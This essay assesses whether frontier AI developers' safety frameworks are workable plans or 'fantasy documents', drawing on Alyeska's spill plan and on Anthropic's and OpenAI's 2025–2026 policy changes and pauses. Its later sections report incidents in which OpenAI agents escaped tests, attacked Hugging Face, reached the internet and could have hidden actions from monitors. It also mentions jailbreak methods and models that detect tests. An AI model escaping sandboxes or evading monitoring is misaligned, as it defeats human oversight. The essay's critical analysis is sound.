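A fantasy is easiest to miss in a promise about outcomes. The company makes the promise, builds the safeguards and then judges whether they are sufficient, usually without an agreed unit of measurement. This is worse than Alyeska's plan in one respect, because the promise is harder to check. Alyeska's planners wrote that crews would recover 65 percent of a large spill, and an observer with a boat could see that they had not. Nothing short of a catastrophe would clearly refute a developer's claim to have "sufficiently" minimized a risk, and even then the developer could say that the risk had been small and the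 outcome unlucky. Years without a disaster are also weak evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, just as 12 years without a disaster were in Prince William Sound.

The critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor, but says OpenAI generally doesn't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the same version as an improvement on this point, saying it sets stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk in practice. Both may be right, since a company can give more detail about the kinds of safeguards it will use without saying how well they have to work.

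Vagueness about outcomes also weakens promises of restraint. In principle, anyone can see whether a company has released a model, but the promise "We will not release this model unless the safeguards are sufficient" binds the company only when its own staff conclude that the safeguards are insufficient. If they are too optimistic, they could release a dangerous model without breaking the promise. A promise not to release a model before a certain date, or before a named outsider approves, does not depend on the staff's judgment.

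Developers have a fair reason for avoiding precise standards. The field changes quickly, and a rule from 2023 may make them waste effort on the wrong safeguards in 2026. Anthropic used to define fixed lists of controls for future levels of capability and found them "overly rigid". It now prefers to ask what a developer should be able to argue about its systems, and to whom. But an outsider can see when an item on a list is missing, whereas someone has to judge an argument for safety. Anthropic accepts this, and writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether they are good enough.

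### The move away from guarantees

Anthropic promised more in the past. The summary of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". Whether Anthropic could train or deploy such models therefore depended on the outcome of its safety measures. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, notes that the first version required Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

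Version 3.0 ended this arrangement in February 2026. Anthropic now says explicitly that it can't make guarantees for three of its four thresholds. Its reasons include attackers who keep adapting and AI systems that may learn to detect and manipulate tests. Anthropic will grade itself on the "public goals" in its safety roadmap, but says they are not hard commitments. It also promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

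This makes the document less of a fantasy by Clarke's definition, since a company that admits it can't guarantee safety isn't claiming control it lacks. Anthropic has published the sort of limits that oil companies kept quiet about. The change made Anthropic somewhat more candid, but it also removed a reason for the company to stop.

The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by an Anthropic insider writing in a personal capacity, argues that the older promise was never as firm as it seemed. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had said explicitly that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. The author grants that it was easy to get the impression that the company had bound itself. This is a good defense against the charge of breaking a promise, but it does little to defend the earlier document, because many readers evidently took more reassurance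 from it than the text supported.

### What the developers may do if competitors are careless

Anthropic explains the change as a response to what it calls a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others go ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

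It therefore promises to delay a model in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that kind of argument. Anthropic must then match their safety or delay until it can. (It adds a third promise, to make a serious effort to adopt a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar, but this does not require a delay.)

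There is a large gap between these two situations. Suppose a careful competitor and a careless one are both close behind Anthropic. Anthropic has no clear lead, and not all of its competitors are safe, so it has not promised to delay in this case, which may well be the most likely one in a close race. Companies also keep much of their research secret, so even in one of the two situations, Anthropic would often struggle to get clear evidence of it. Anthropic acknowledges this in the policy, calling these commitments "necessarily high-level and limited".

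The collective action argument has some force, because a pause by one company would do little good if a less careful rival released an equally dangerous model a month later. But every developer can use the argument at once. If three companies each continue because the other two might, all three continue, even if each would prefer that everyone stopped. Anthropic's policy contains some checks on this reasoning. When a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. If Anthropic also judges that the risk from the whole industry is high, it must explain how the comparison affected its decision and what it has done to warn the public.

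OpenAI has a similar clause, which lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said in 2025 that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The announcement is the most useful of these conditions for outsiders, because they would at least know that OpenAI had lowered its standard.

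Google DeepMind's position is milder, at least in ConductAtlas' summary. The company acknowledges that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them, and that some of its monitoring tools are still in development. The first point is true of security in general, since protecting one model helps less if thieves can steal a similar one elsewhere. It explains the limits of the measures without permitting the company to weaken them, though a company could later use it to justify doing so.

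### Quieter ways to change a promise

Any developer can also escape a commitment by rewriting its framework. At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company publishes each new version with a list of differences, which makes changes visible but doesn't prevent them. In early November 2026, as it neared its research threshold, Anthropic was considering another update, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. The stated aim was to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, so the change could make the policy stricter. Even so, the company can rewrite a rule just as it begins to apply. In Alaska, by contrast, tanker companies need the state's approval for substantive changes to their spill plans.

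Anthropic's policy also leaves room for interpretation. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Anthropic must get outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Anthropic's officers, board or trust decide whether that is so, though the trust can also request a review at any time. Anthropic promises to keep to the safeguards it describes in a risk report or to report noteworthy changes. It can therefore weaken a safeguard without breaking the policy if it reports the change later, although it is supposed to try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk.

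Some of the more precise promises of late 2026 are not in the frameworks. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in a blog post that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* points out that he recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post. Fourteen days is short, but anyone with access to the company's logs could check whether it had waited that long. OpenAI made a similarly concrete statement that month, saying that the responsible approach for now was to train frontier models with no live internet access.

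The broadest promise of restraint also comes from Amodei (2026), who says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he believes AI can be built safely and that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". The promise depends entirely on what the company believes, and he doesn't say what evidence would change its mind. He hopes to formalize the new measures over time, but until then Anthropic could drop them without the board approval and published list of changes that its policy requires.

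### Before and after a disaster

The plans Clarke describes mostly take effect after something has gone wrong, whereas the frameworks mostly state what must be true before a company trains a model, lets its staff use it or sells it. A developer can keep such a promise by holding the model back. Developers also apply their thresholds more often than organizations use disaster plans. Testing a new model every few months gives a company repeated chances to find out whether its tests and reviews work, and gives outsiders repeated chances to watch.

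The disadvantage is that the frameworks offer less help if prevention fails. Anthropic's current policy has no section on responding to an incident, shutting down a released model or warning the authorities during an emergency. The company says it keeps the policy focused on its most central measures and covers legal requirements in separate documents, so it may have such procedures elsewhere. But someone who read only the policy would not learn what Anthropic would do if someone stole a dangerous model. ’t Hart saw a more extreme version of this gap in Japan's nuclear planning.

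OpenAI says more about emergencies, but in a separate document written with regulators in mind. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has a section on critical safety incidents, with steps for detecting, sorting, investigating and responding to them, and for reporting them outside the company. OpenAI (2026) said the document was meant to show how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, while the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

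The most detailed emergency procedure in Anthropic's public material concerns jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic described how it would respond to a new jailbreak, in a plan it called non-binding. Automated monitors or paid outside testers would detect the jailbreak, and engineers would retrain the filters that screen requests and answers. If they could not fix the filters immediately, they would change the model's instructions to reinforce its limits. Human reviewers would handle difficult cases, and the company was working on a way to share information about threats with partners.

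Like an electric utility's storm plan, this could be a working plan in Clarke's sense, because people try to jailbreak models all the time and the staff can practice on real cases and learn which fixes work. That experience would not help with the theft of a model's weights. Anthropic can retrain a filter on its own computers within days, but a thief can run a copy of the model elsewhere without the filter, and Anthropic can't switch that copy off.

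## Do the frameworks rest on tested knowledge?

Alyeska's planners had never cleaned up a large oil spill, so they took their figures from small ones and assumed calm seas. AI developers likewise have never dealt with a catastrophe caused by one of their models, so they rely on methods from older industries and on tests that stand in for the real danger. How far anyone can trust the frameworks therefore depends on whether those methods work for AI and how well the tests predict what a model would do in the world.

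### Levels named after biosafety levels

Anthropic sorted its precautions into AI Safety Levels, named after the biosafety levels used in laboratories. At the lowest biosafety level, people can work with harmless bacteria on an open bench. At biosafety level 4, they handle viruses such as Ebola, typically in sealed suits and in rooms with filtered air. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with over 100 expert contributors, describes the AI levels in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Level 2 applied to models with early signs of dangerous capabilities, and level 3 to models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic had not yet defined level 4.

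Matching precautions to the hazard makes sense in AI as in biology, and so does having the containment ready before the dangerous work begins. But biologists know from a long record of outbreaks and laboratory infections how a virus spreads and how many people it kills, and they can check whether their filters stop it. AI developers have to infer from tests how dangerous a model is. They also sell access to their models to millions of people, whereas a laboratory can keep a virus in a freezer. The biosafety levels are thus an affinity in Clarke's sense, since using the name gives AI developers some of the confidence that biologists earned through experience. By leaving level 4 blank, Anthropic at least admitted that it did not yet know what that level would require.

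Feakins and colleagues compare such levels with the "safety integrity levels" used in engineering, and the comparison shows that they lack the data behind the engineering levels. Engineers begin with a risk assessment and work out how reliable a protective device has to be. If dangerous pressure builds up in a tank once every ten years, and the owner will accept an explosion no more than once in a thousand years, the relief valve may fail at most once in every hundred times it is needed. Engineers can do this calculation because they have counted pressure surges and tested many valves.

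An AI developer doing the same for biological weapons would need to know how often people will try to make one with its model and how often its safeguards will fail to stop them. Nobody has a good figure for the attempts, and the failure rate can change whenever someone finds a new jailbreak. Industry standards, such as ISO 26262 for cars, also define the integrity levels, whereas AI developers set their own. Feakins and colleagues think common standards could help in AI, though they acknowledge some engineers have long had reservations about integrity levels.

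### Safety cases from nuclear power and aviation

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that the practice spread after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Companies had been following fixed design rules, which critics said did not make them examine the safety of a system as a whole. In a safety case, a company has to argue that its system is safe enough, and the reader should assume it is unsafe until convinced.

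Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an AI model that many people can use. The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The developer argues that the model is unable to cause such harm because its capabilities stay below set limits. The evidence includes test results, expert advice on where the limits belong, and reports from outsiders who attacked the model. The developer also states when the argument holds. For example, it allows for a year of improvements in how people use the model and must write a new safety case once improvements exceed that allowance. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that such an argument would be sound.

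This way of arguing is useful for AI because a developer making a safety case has to explain why a threshold is in the right place, whereas under a framework it may simply treat any model below the threshold as safe to release. Alyeska would similarly have struggled to explain why it expected its crews to recover a slightly larger share of a spill fifty times as big.

No test can directly show that a risk is as low as one in ten million per year. Aircraft engineers calculate such figures from the known failure rates of parts, and even those calculations can be badly wrong, as Boeing's were for the 787's batteries. An AI model has no parts with known failure rates. Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous capabilities.

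Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers have borrowed only the end of the safety-case process. Most safety cases for AI concern a finished model shortly before release. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the final tests are only part of the argument that it is safe. A developer that took this approach to the risk of biological weapons would start with the information in the training data. It would then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards, and record what risk remained and who had accepted it.

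They also argue that because advocates justify safety cases for AI mainly by pointing to their use in other dangerous industries, the justification no longer applies if AI developers leave out the methods those industries used. This seems right, although safety cases are not well tested in those industries either. According to Buhl and colleagues, there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. Critics say that they give a false sense of assurance because a good one is very hard to write or review.

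### How twelve frameworks scored

Outside researchers graded twelve companies' frameworks against risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They first published their results in December 2025 and have since revised them. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 weighted criteria in four areas. A bare mention earned 10 percent, and a decent account with important gaps earned 50. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

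Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The last column of the table gives the score a company would get if it copied the best provision from any of the twelve for each criterion.

| Area | Median | Highest score | All best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
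| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The researchers consider the analysis and evaluation of risks the weakest area. Even a company that copied every good idea from its competitors would score only 39 percent there, compared with 75 percent for governance. They suggest that companies could improve governance by adopting practices that banking and nuclear power have used for decades, such as risk committees and internal auditors. But they think good methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. If so, better risk analysis would have to wait for new research.

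No company stated both the probability and the severity of the risk it would accept. OpenAI, for example, counted harm as severe if it killed or badly injured thousands of people or did economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not say what chance of such harm it would accept. No company set a numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on how often jailbreaks may succeed. The median score for measures to keep humans in control of AI systems was 6 percent.

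The researchers read only the frameworks and chose a deliberately demanding standard, so a low score does not prove that a company manages risk badly. They also scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, so its score does not reflect the 2026 rewrite. Their own organization had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

The researchers acknowledge that they checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process would work. This is the larger problem for anyone looking for fantasy documents. A high score would not show that a framework rests on tested knowledge. Alyeska's planners, for example, might have scored well for precision because they stated exactly how much oil would remain after a large spill.

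Bengio and colleagues also write that AI developers, unlike companies in aviation and nuclear power, typically set no explicit quantitative risk thresholds in their frameworks. They consider the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain because most are recent, little information about them is public, and there are no standardized outside audits.

### Should developers put numbers on the risk?

In an essay published by MIRI, three writers who do not claim to speak for the whole institute see the missing numbers as a sign of unreasonable confidence. They argue that a developer should estimate the total risk its work poses to society and stop if that risk exceeds the expected benefits. They compare AI development to walking through a minefield, where people need to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and allow for the ones they can't detect. They think most developers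 try to avoid known dangers, but almost none allow for dangers they have missed.

The authors find this overconfidence in the wording of the frameworks. Anthropic wrote that its level 2 precautions were appropriate for all its current models. The authors insert "we believe" into that statement because a test can miss a dangerous ability, so a reassuring result doesn't prove that the model lacks it. They want developers to estimate how often their tests miss something, how reliable their safeguards are, and how much remaining risk they would accept. They cite NASA, which frequently publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure.

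Some of this criticism is out of date. The essay covers frameworks from December 2023 to March 2025, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since replaced theirs. Anthropic now says that it cannot guarantee safety at three of its four thresholds, which answers part of the charge of overconfidence. But the frameworks have become weaker in another respect. The essay credits OpenAI for promising in 2023 to keep looking for unknown categories of catastrophic risk, while in the later grading no company scored above 10 percent for committing to such a process.

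Numbers alone would not turn a framework into a working plan, since Alyeska's plan was full of them. Hutchinson and his colleagues warned that a guess can look firmer in a table. The MIRI authors expect people to dispute any figures the developers publish. They say this is largely the point of publishing them, because critics can only correct an estimate they can see. Clarke could expose Alyeska's 65 percent because the company had written it down. But he did so after the spill, and the regulators who saw the figure beforehand approved the plan.

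The main argument against numbers is that they would be falsely precise. Anthropic has complained that fixed lists of controls were "overly rigid", and a list of fixed figures could have the same fault. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, an early assessment of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, asks for quantified thresholds but grants that it is natural to want to avoid too much quantification while the science is young. Developers might tick boxes that soon go out of date instead of using their judgment.

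Giving a range would answer much of this objection. A developer that put a risk between one in a hundred and one in a hundred thousand would not be claiming precision, and readers would learn how little it knew, though they might also be alarmed. The MIRI authors suspect that developers avoid honest estimates because such estimates would discourage investors and make policymakers question whether the companies should exist, but they admit they can only guess at the mixture of motives.

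### Assuming the worst about biology

Developers can also act without a precise estimate by treating a model as dangerous whenever they cannot show that it is safe. OpenAI did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for a High rating, but it applied the safeguards for that rating anyway. The model would refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and a system would flag suspicious requests for experts to review. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote on social media that it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such measures (Fortune, 2025).

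OpenAI made the same choice for GPT-5 that year and explained it in nearly the same words. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

OpenAI assumed that its model might be dangerous, although it had no proof. Best-case planners instead assume a good outcome without evidence, as Alyeska did when it assumed that its crews could recover half of a huge slick at sea. OpenAI's precaution means that someone has to pay the experts who review requests, and that biologists with legitimate questions may get refusals.

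But OpenAI was cautious only about the model's abilities. It still had to judge whether its safeguards would work, and the High rating is no evidence either way. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises the decision to act without definitive evidence as a model for the industry, but treats whether the framework succeeds in preventing misuse as an open question.

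### What happened in the laboratory

OpenAI's caution made sense because the available tests were only proxies for what it wanted to know. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had outperformed experts on written tests about laboratory protocols and how to troubleshoot them. But such tests can't show whether a beginner could get the right advice from a model and then carry it out by hand.

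*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues, tested this more directly in a randomized trial. In the trial, 153 novices did hands-on laboratory work, some with the help of language models and some without. The few earlier studies of this kind had ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks. The team registered its plans in advance and had independent judges assess the results. On the main measure, 5.2 percent of the novices with language models succeeded, compared with 6.6 percent of those without.

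The models' high scores on written tests therefore did not translate into a clear advantage in the laboratory. This result was not available in July 2025, and it is weak evidence that OpenAI had been too cautious. If the two groups were about the same size, the percentages correspond to four successes in one and five in the other, so chance could easily have hidden a real effect. A rough calculation shows that the results would still be compatible with a benefit of about six percentage points, which would nearly double the success rate. The tasks were also so hard that more than nine in ten people failed with or without a model, which made it difficult to see whether a model had brought someone closer to success.

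The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of 2026. It tested mid-2025 models, and developers had released newer ones by the time the results came out in February 2026. People have also had more time to learn how to use AI models. No comparable trial of a 2026 model appears to have been published. Laboratory trials take months, so at the current pace they will usually describe models that are no longer the most capable. A developer that waited for such evidence before adding safeguards would usually add them too late.

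Proxies can also make a model look safer than it is. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, but they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Developers therefore cannot assume that their tests exaggerate the danger.

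### Which bad conditions developers plan for

Developers plan for hostile conditions more seriously than Alyeska did. They expect people to attack their safeguards, and they pay outsiders to try it first. In the 2023 version of its framework, OpenAI promised to test models it had adapted to be as dangerous as it could make them. Microsoft committed to retesting its models at least every six months, in case new techniques had made them more capable. NVIDIA promised regular safety drills.

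Developers are less prepared for their own tests to fail. The MIRI researchers point out that a test shows the least a model can do, because someone may later find a better way to use it. A company that treats the result as the most the model can do is making a best-case assumption, much as Alyeska did when it assumed calm seas. Testers can also miss a weakness. In a simple example from Bengio and colleagues, researchers got around some models' safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. Models have also become better at telling tests from real use, and may behave differently when they detect a test.

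Some tests have become too easy. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. Above that level, a developer knows that its model can do long tasks but can't reliably measure how long they can be. This matters for Anthropic's threshold for automated research, since human researchers often work on a project for months.

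A developer can again assume the worst and treat such a model as past the threshold. But the protection then depends on the safeguards, whose strength is also hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviors.

### Publishing the bad news

Alyeska's managers privately doubted that they could clean up even a medium spill, but they told regulators otherwise in their plan. AI developers have published some of their doubts, which is probably the clearest difference between their documents and Alyeska's plan. In 2026, for example, Anthropic conceded that its assessments of AI research had been subjective, and said in a system card that it was not certain its newest model was below the threshold. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical for cyberattacks.

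Some of these disclosures are better evidence of candor than others. A high rating for cyberattacks warns the public, but it also advertises a powerful product, and OpenAI soon offered a model with the same rating to security researchers. Anthropic had less to gain by admitting that its assessments were subjective. That admission gives critics an argument and makes the company's other reassurances less persuasive, so it is hard to explain as public relations alone.

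Developers still choose what to publish. METR saw an unredacted risk report from Anthropic, but most outsiders cannot tell whether a developer's private doubts go further than its published ones.

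## Have developers kept their commitments when that was costly?

A developer loses little by admitting doubts about a model, but it gives something up when it delays the model because of them. By late 2026 there were enough such cases to apply the fifth test, which is whether an organization has followed its plan when that meant giving something up. The answer depends on what the developer had promised in writing, what it stood to lose by keeping the promise, and whether it acted because of the promise or for some other reason.

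### Late reports and late changes

Publishing a system card is one of the easier commitments for a developer to keep. In July 2023, Google and OpenAI were among the companies that pledged to the White House to publish reports on significant new models. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without such a report. It published a short one about three weeks later and said the first release had been experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, arguing that it was not a frontier model.

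The pledge applied only to models beyond the industry's frontier, so OpenAI could argue that it had not broken it. Google's argument is weaker because the public could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro, whatever the company called the release. Keeping the pledge would have required some staff time or a delay of a few weeks. Google did not wait, which suggests that nobody who could delay a release treated the report as a condition for it.

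OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025, the day before it released its o3 model. The new version no longer covered the danger that a model might be too good at persuading people. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for regulators or for its own usage rules. There is no sign that the old version would have held o3 back, though the timing looks bad. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than "Medium" for persuasion, and the old framework allowed release at that level.

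### Anthropic's third safety level

Anthropic's activation of its level 3 precautions in May 2025 is a better example of a developer following its framework. Anthropic had not established that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had passed the biological and chemical weapons threshold that required these precautions, but it said it could no longer rule this out. It released the model with filters that screen requests and answers about such weapons, and with tighter security against theft of the model's weights.

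Anthropic's filters use computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, and tighter security slows down its staff. The company had already described this level of protection in its policy, and it acted on test results instead of waiting for an accident. Its framework seems to have driven the decision, and OpenAI's framework seems to have done the same two months later, when OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT Agent.

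But Anthropic had changed the standard eight days before the release. Version 2.2 of its policy narrowed the level 3 security requirement to exclude theft by some employees with access to the systems that process model weights. The earlier requirement may have been unrealistic, since such employees are very hard to stop. Still, because Anthropic narrowed the requirement just before it had to meet it, the episode is weaker evidence that it keeps its commitments on security than on the filters, which it did build and pay for.

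### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

Nine months later, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its best-known promise from version 3.0 of its policy. It had written in the first version that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if its safety procedures fell behind, a passage PC Gamer quotes. Keeping the pledge could have meant stopping work on the company's main product for an unknown period while its competitors carried on.

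Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost. The policy itself contains a longer version of this collective action argument. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and some concluded that no AI developer's safety promises are worth anything.

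Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but one critic recalled that its employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. If so, they gave outsiders a stronger assurance than the document contained.

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before anyone could see whether the company would keep it. There is no public evidence that a pause was due in February 2026, when Anthropic judged its newest model to be below the threshold for AI research. Withdrawing the promise was more honest than keeping it on paper and ignoring it once a pause was due, and it gave customers and governments a chance to react.

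Dropping the pledge to pause still fails the fifth test. A developer without competitors could pause without losing much, so a pledge to pause matters mainly when there are competitors. Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping the pledge, so it abandoned the pledge under the same conditions in which people needed it. Anthropic could reply that in 2023 it had hoped for regulation or matching promises from other companies, and that neither arrived on the scale it needed. That would explain the change, but it would also mean that the original promise depended on events Anthropic didn't control.

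### What OpenAI held back in 2026

OpenAI's record in 2026 contains the most expensive restraint so far. The company stopped or limited work several times between July and October, for different reasons:

| Decision | What OpenAI held back | For how long | Immediate reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer pause | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, but until August 28 for its largest run | The July attack on Hugging Face |
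| Controls on Astra, August 7 | Internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements | Varied, with much of it still paused on August 18 | Test results |
| Limits on Astra's release, September 1 | Wide access to its most advanced cyber abilities | No end date given | Its Critical rating |
| September pause | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | 11 days by OpenAI's count | A model in training reached the internet |
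| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 28 | A release planned for October | No end date given | Poor results in two safety evaluations |

OpenAI's framework requires sufficient safeguards for a Critical model even during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". In practice, this means the company must stop work on any Critical model that lacks them. The framework has no general rule requiring a pause after an accident.

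### The summer pause

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way of running code, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

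OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. (In this kind of training, a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success.) Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. According to Fortune (2026), smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on products for customers continued during that longer hold.

The framework did not clearly require this pause. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable model at the time, only High for cyberattacks, and Astra was not involved in the attack. The duty to have safeguards during development applied only to models rated Critical, and none of the models involved had that rating.

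OpenAI had given the danger some attention. The critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* credits the 2025 version with giving prominence to the risk that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, could cause harm while employees use it. But the review considers the planned safeguards inadequate. OpenAI itself wrote in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and it began rewriting the framework.

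According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI stressed that its new measures were part of a broader tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the attack. This may be true of the measures as a whole, but the two-week pause is harder to explain that way, because OpenAI wrote on September 1 that it had paused the training after the incident to strengthen its systems.

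The cost is also hard to judge from outside. OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no amount. It did estimate that its expanded monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored. That is a substantial recurring expense, and someone with access to the company's accounts could check it more easily than a general statement about delays.

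### Astra and the Critical threshold

The August 7 decision about Astra is the one that most plausibly came from the framework. Over a few days, internal evaluations showed a large advance in cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company concluded on the evening of August 6 that it could not rule out the Critical level. The next day, OpenAI announced that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also describes the slowdown as required by the framework.

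OpenAI did somewhat more than its commitment required. The duty begins when a model reaches Critical, and on August 7 the company knew only that Astra might have reached that level, so it could have kept working until it was sure. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety research to the new secure systems before other work.

The final designation came on September 1, 25 days after the first warning. When OpenAI announced it, the company also said it now judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. A small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber abilities first, and access would expand later through Daybreak Blue, a program for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI expected the safeguards to inconvenience legitimate users more than it ultimately wanted, so it again accepted some commercial cost.

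OpenAI supported its judgment with figures. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, 85 of every 1,000 such attempts would get past Astra's refusals, and OpenAI would need its filters and monitoring to catch them. OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when it faced very hard tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none.

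Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports, however, that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, found that in simulations Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks on software supply chains. OpenAI and the institute tested different situations, so both results can be correct. But the institute's result makes it harder to accept OpenAI's description of Astra as its "most aligned model to date" based on OpenAI's own traps.

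OpenAI thus kept its promise, as the company interpreted it. The framework required sufficient safeguards, and OpenAI decided that it had them. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on such questions, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. The delay of a few weeks and the restricted release were real sacrifices, but they don't show what the leadership would have done if the safeguards had needed another year.

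### The September pause and how it ended

On September 20 a research model in training that was supposed to work offline exploited a weakness in OpenAI's network and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models more widely on September 25, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), hours after disclosing that it was reviewing how its agents had behaved on government websites. The company said it would resume only when it was "confident" that it had additional safeguards.

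OpenAI resumed training on October 1 and announced this on October 23. It said the pause had lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That fits a start on September 20, while counting from September 25 would give six days. OpenAI may have counted from when it stopped the affected run, several days before the wider halt became public.

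Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. Some used previously unknown flaws to reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and cut its training systems off from the internet. A symbolic pause would not have needed these changes. The exercise also fits the fourth test, because it found failures and led to repairs.

OpenAI did not need any outsider's approval to restart training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told both organizations that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified the fixes.

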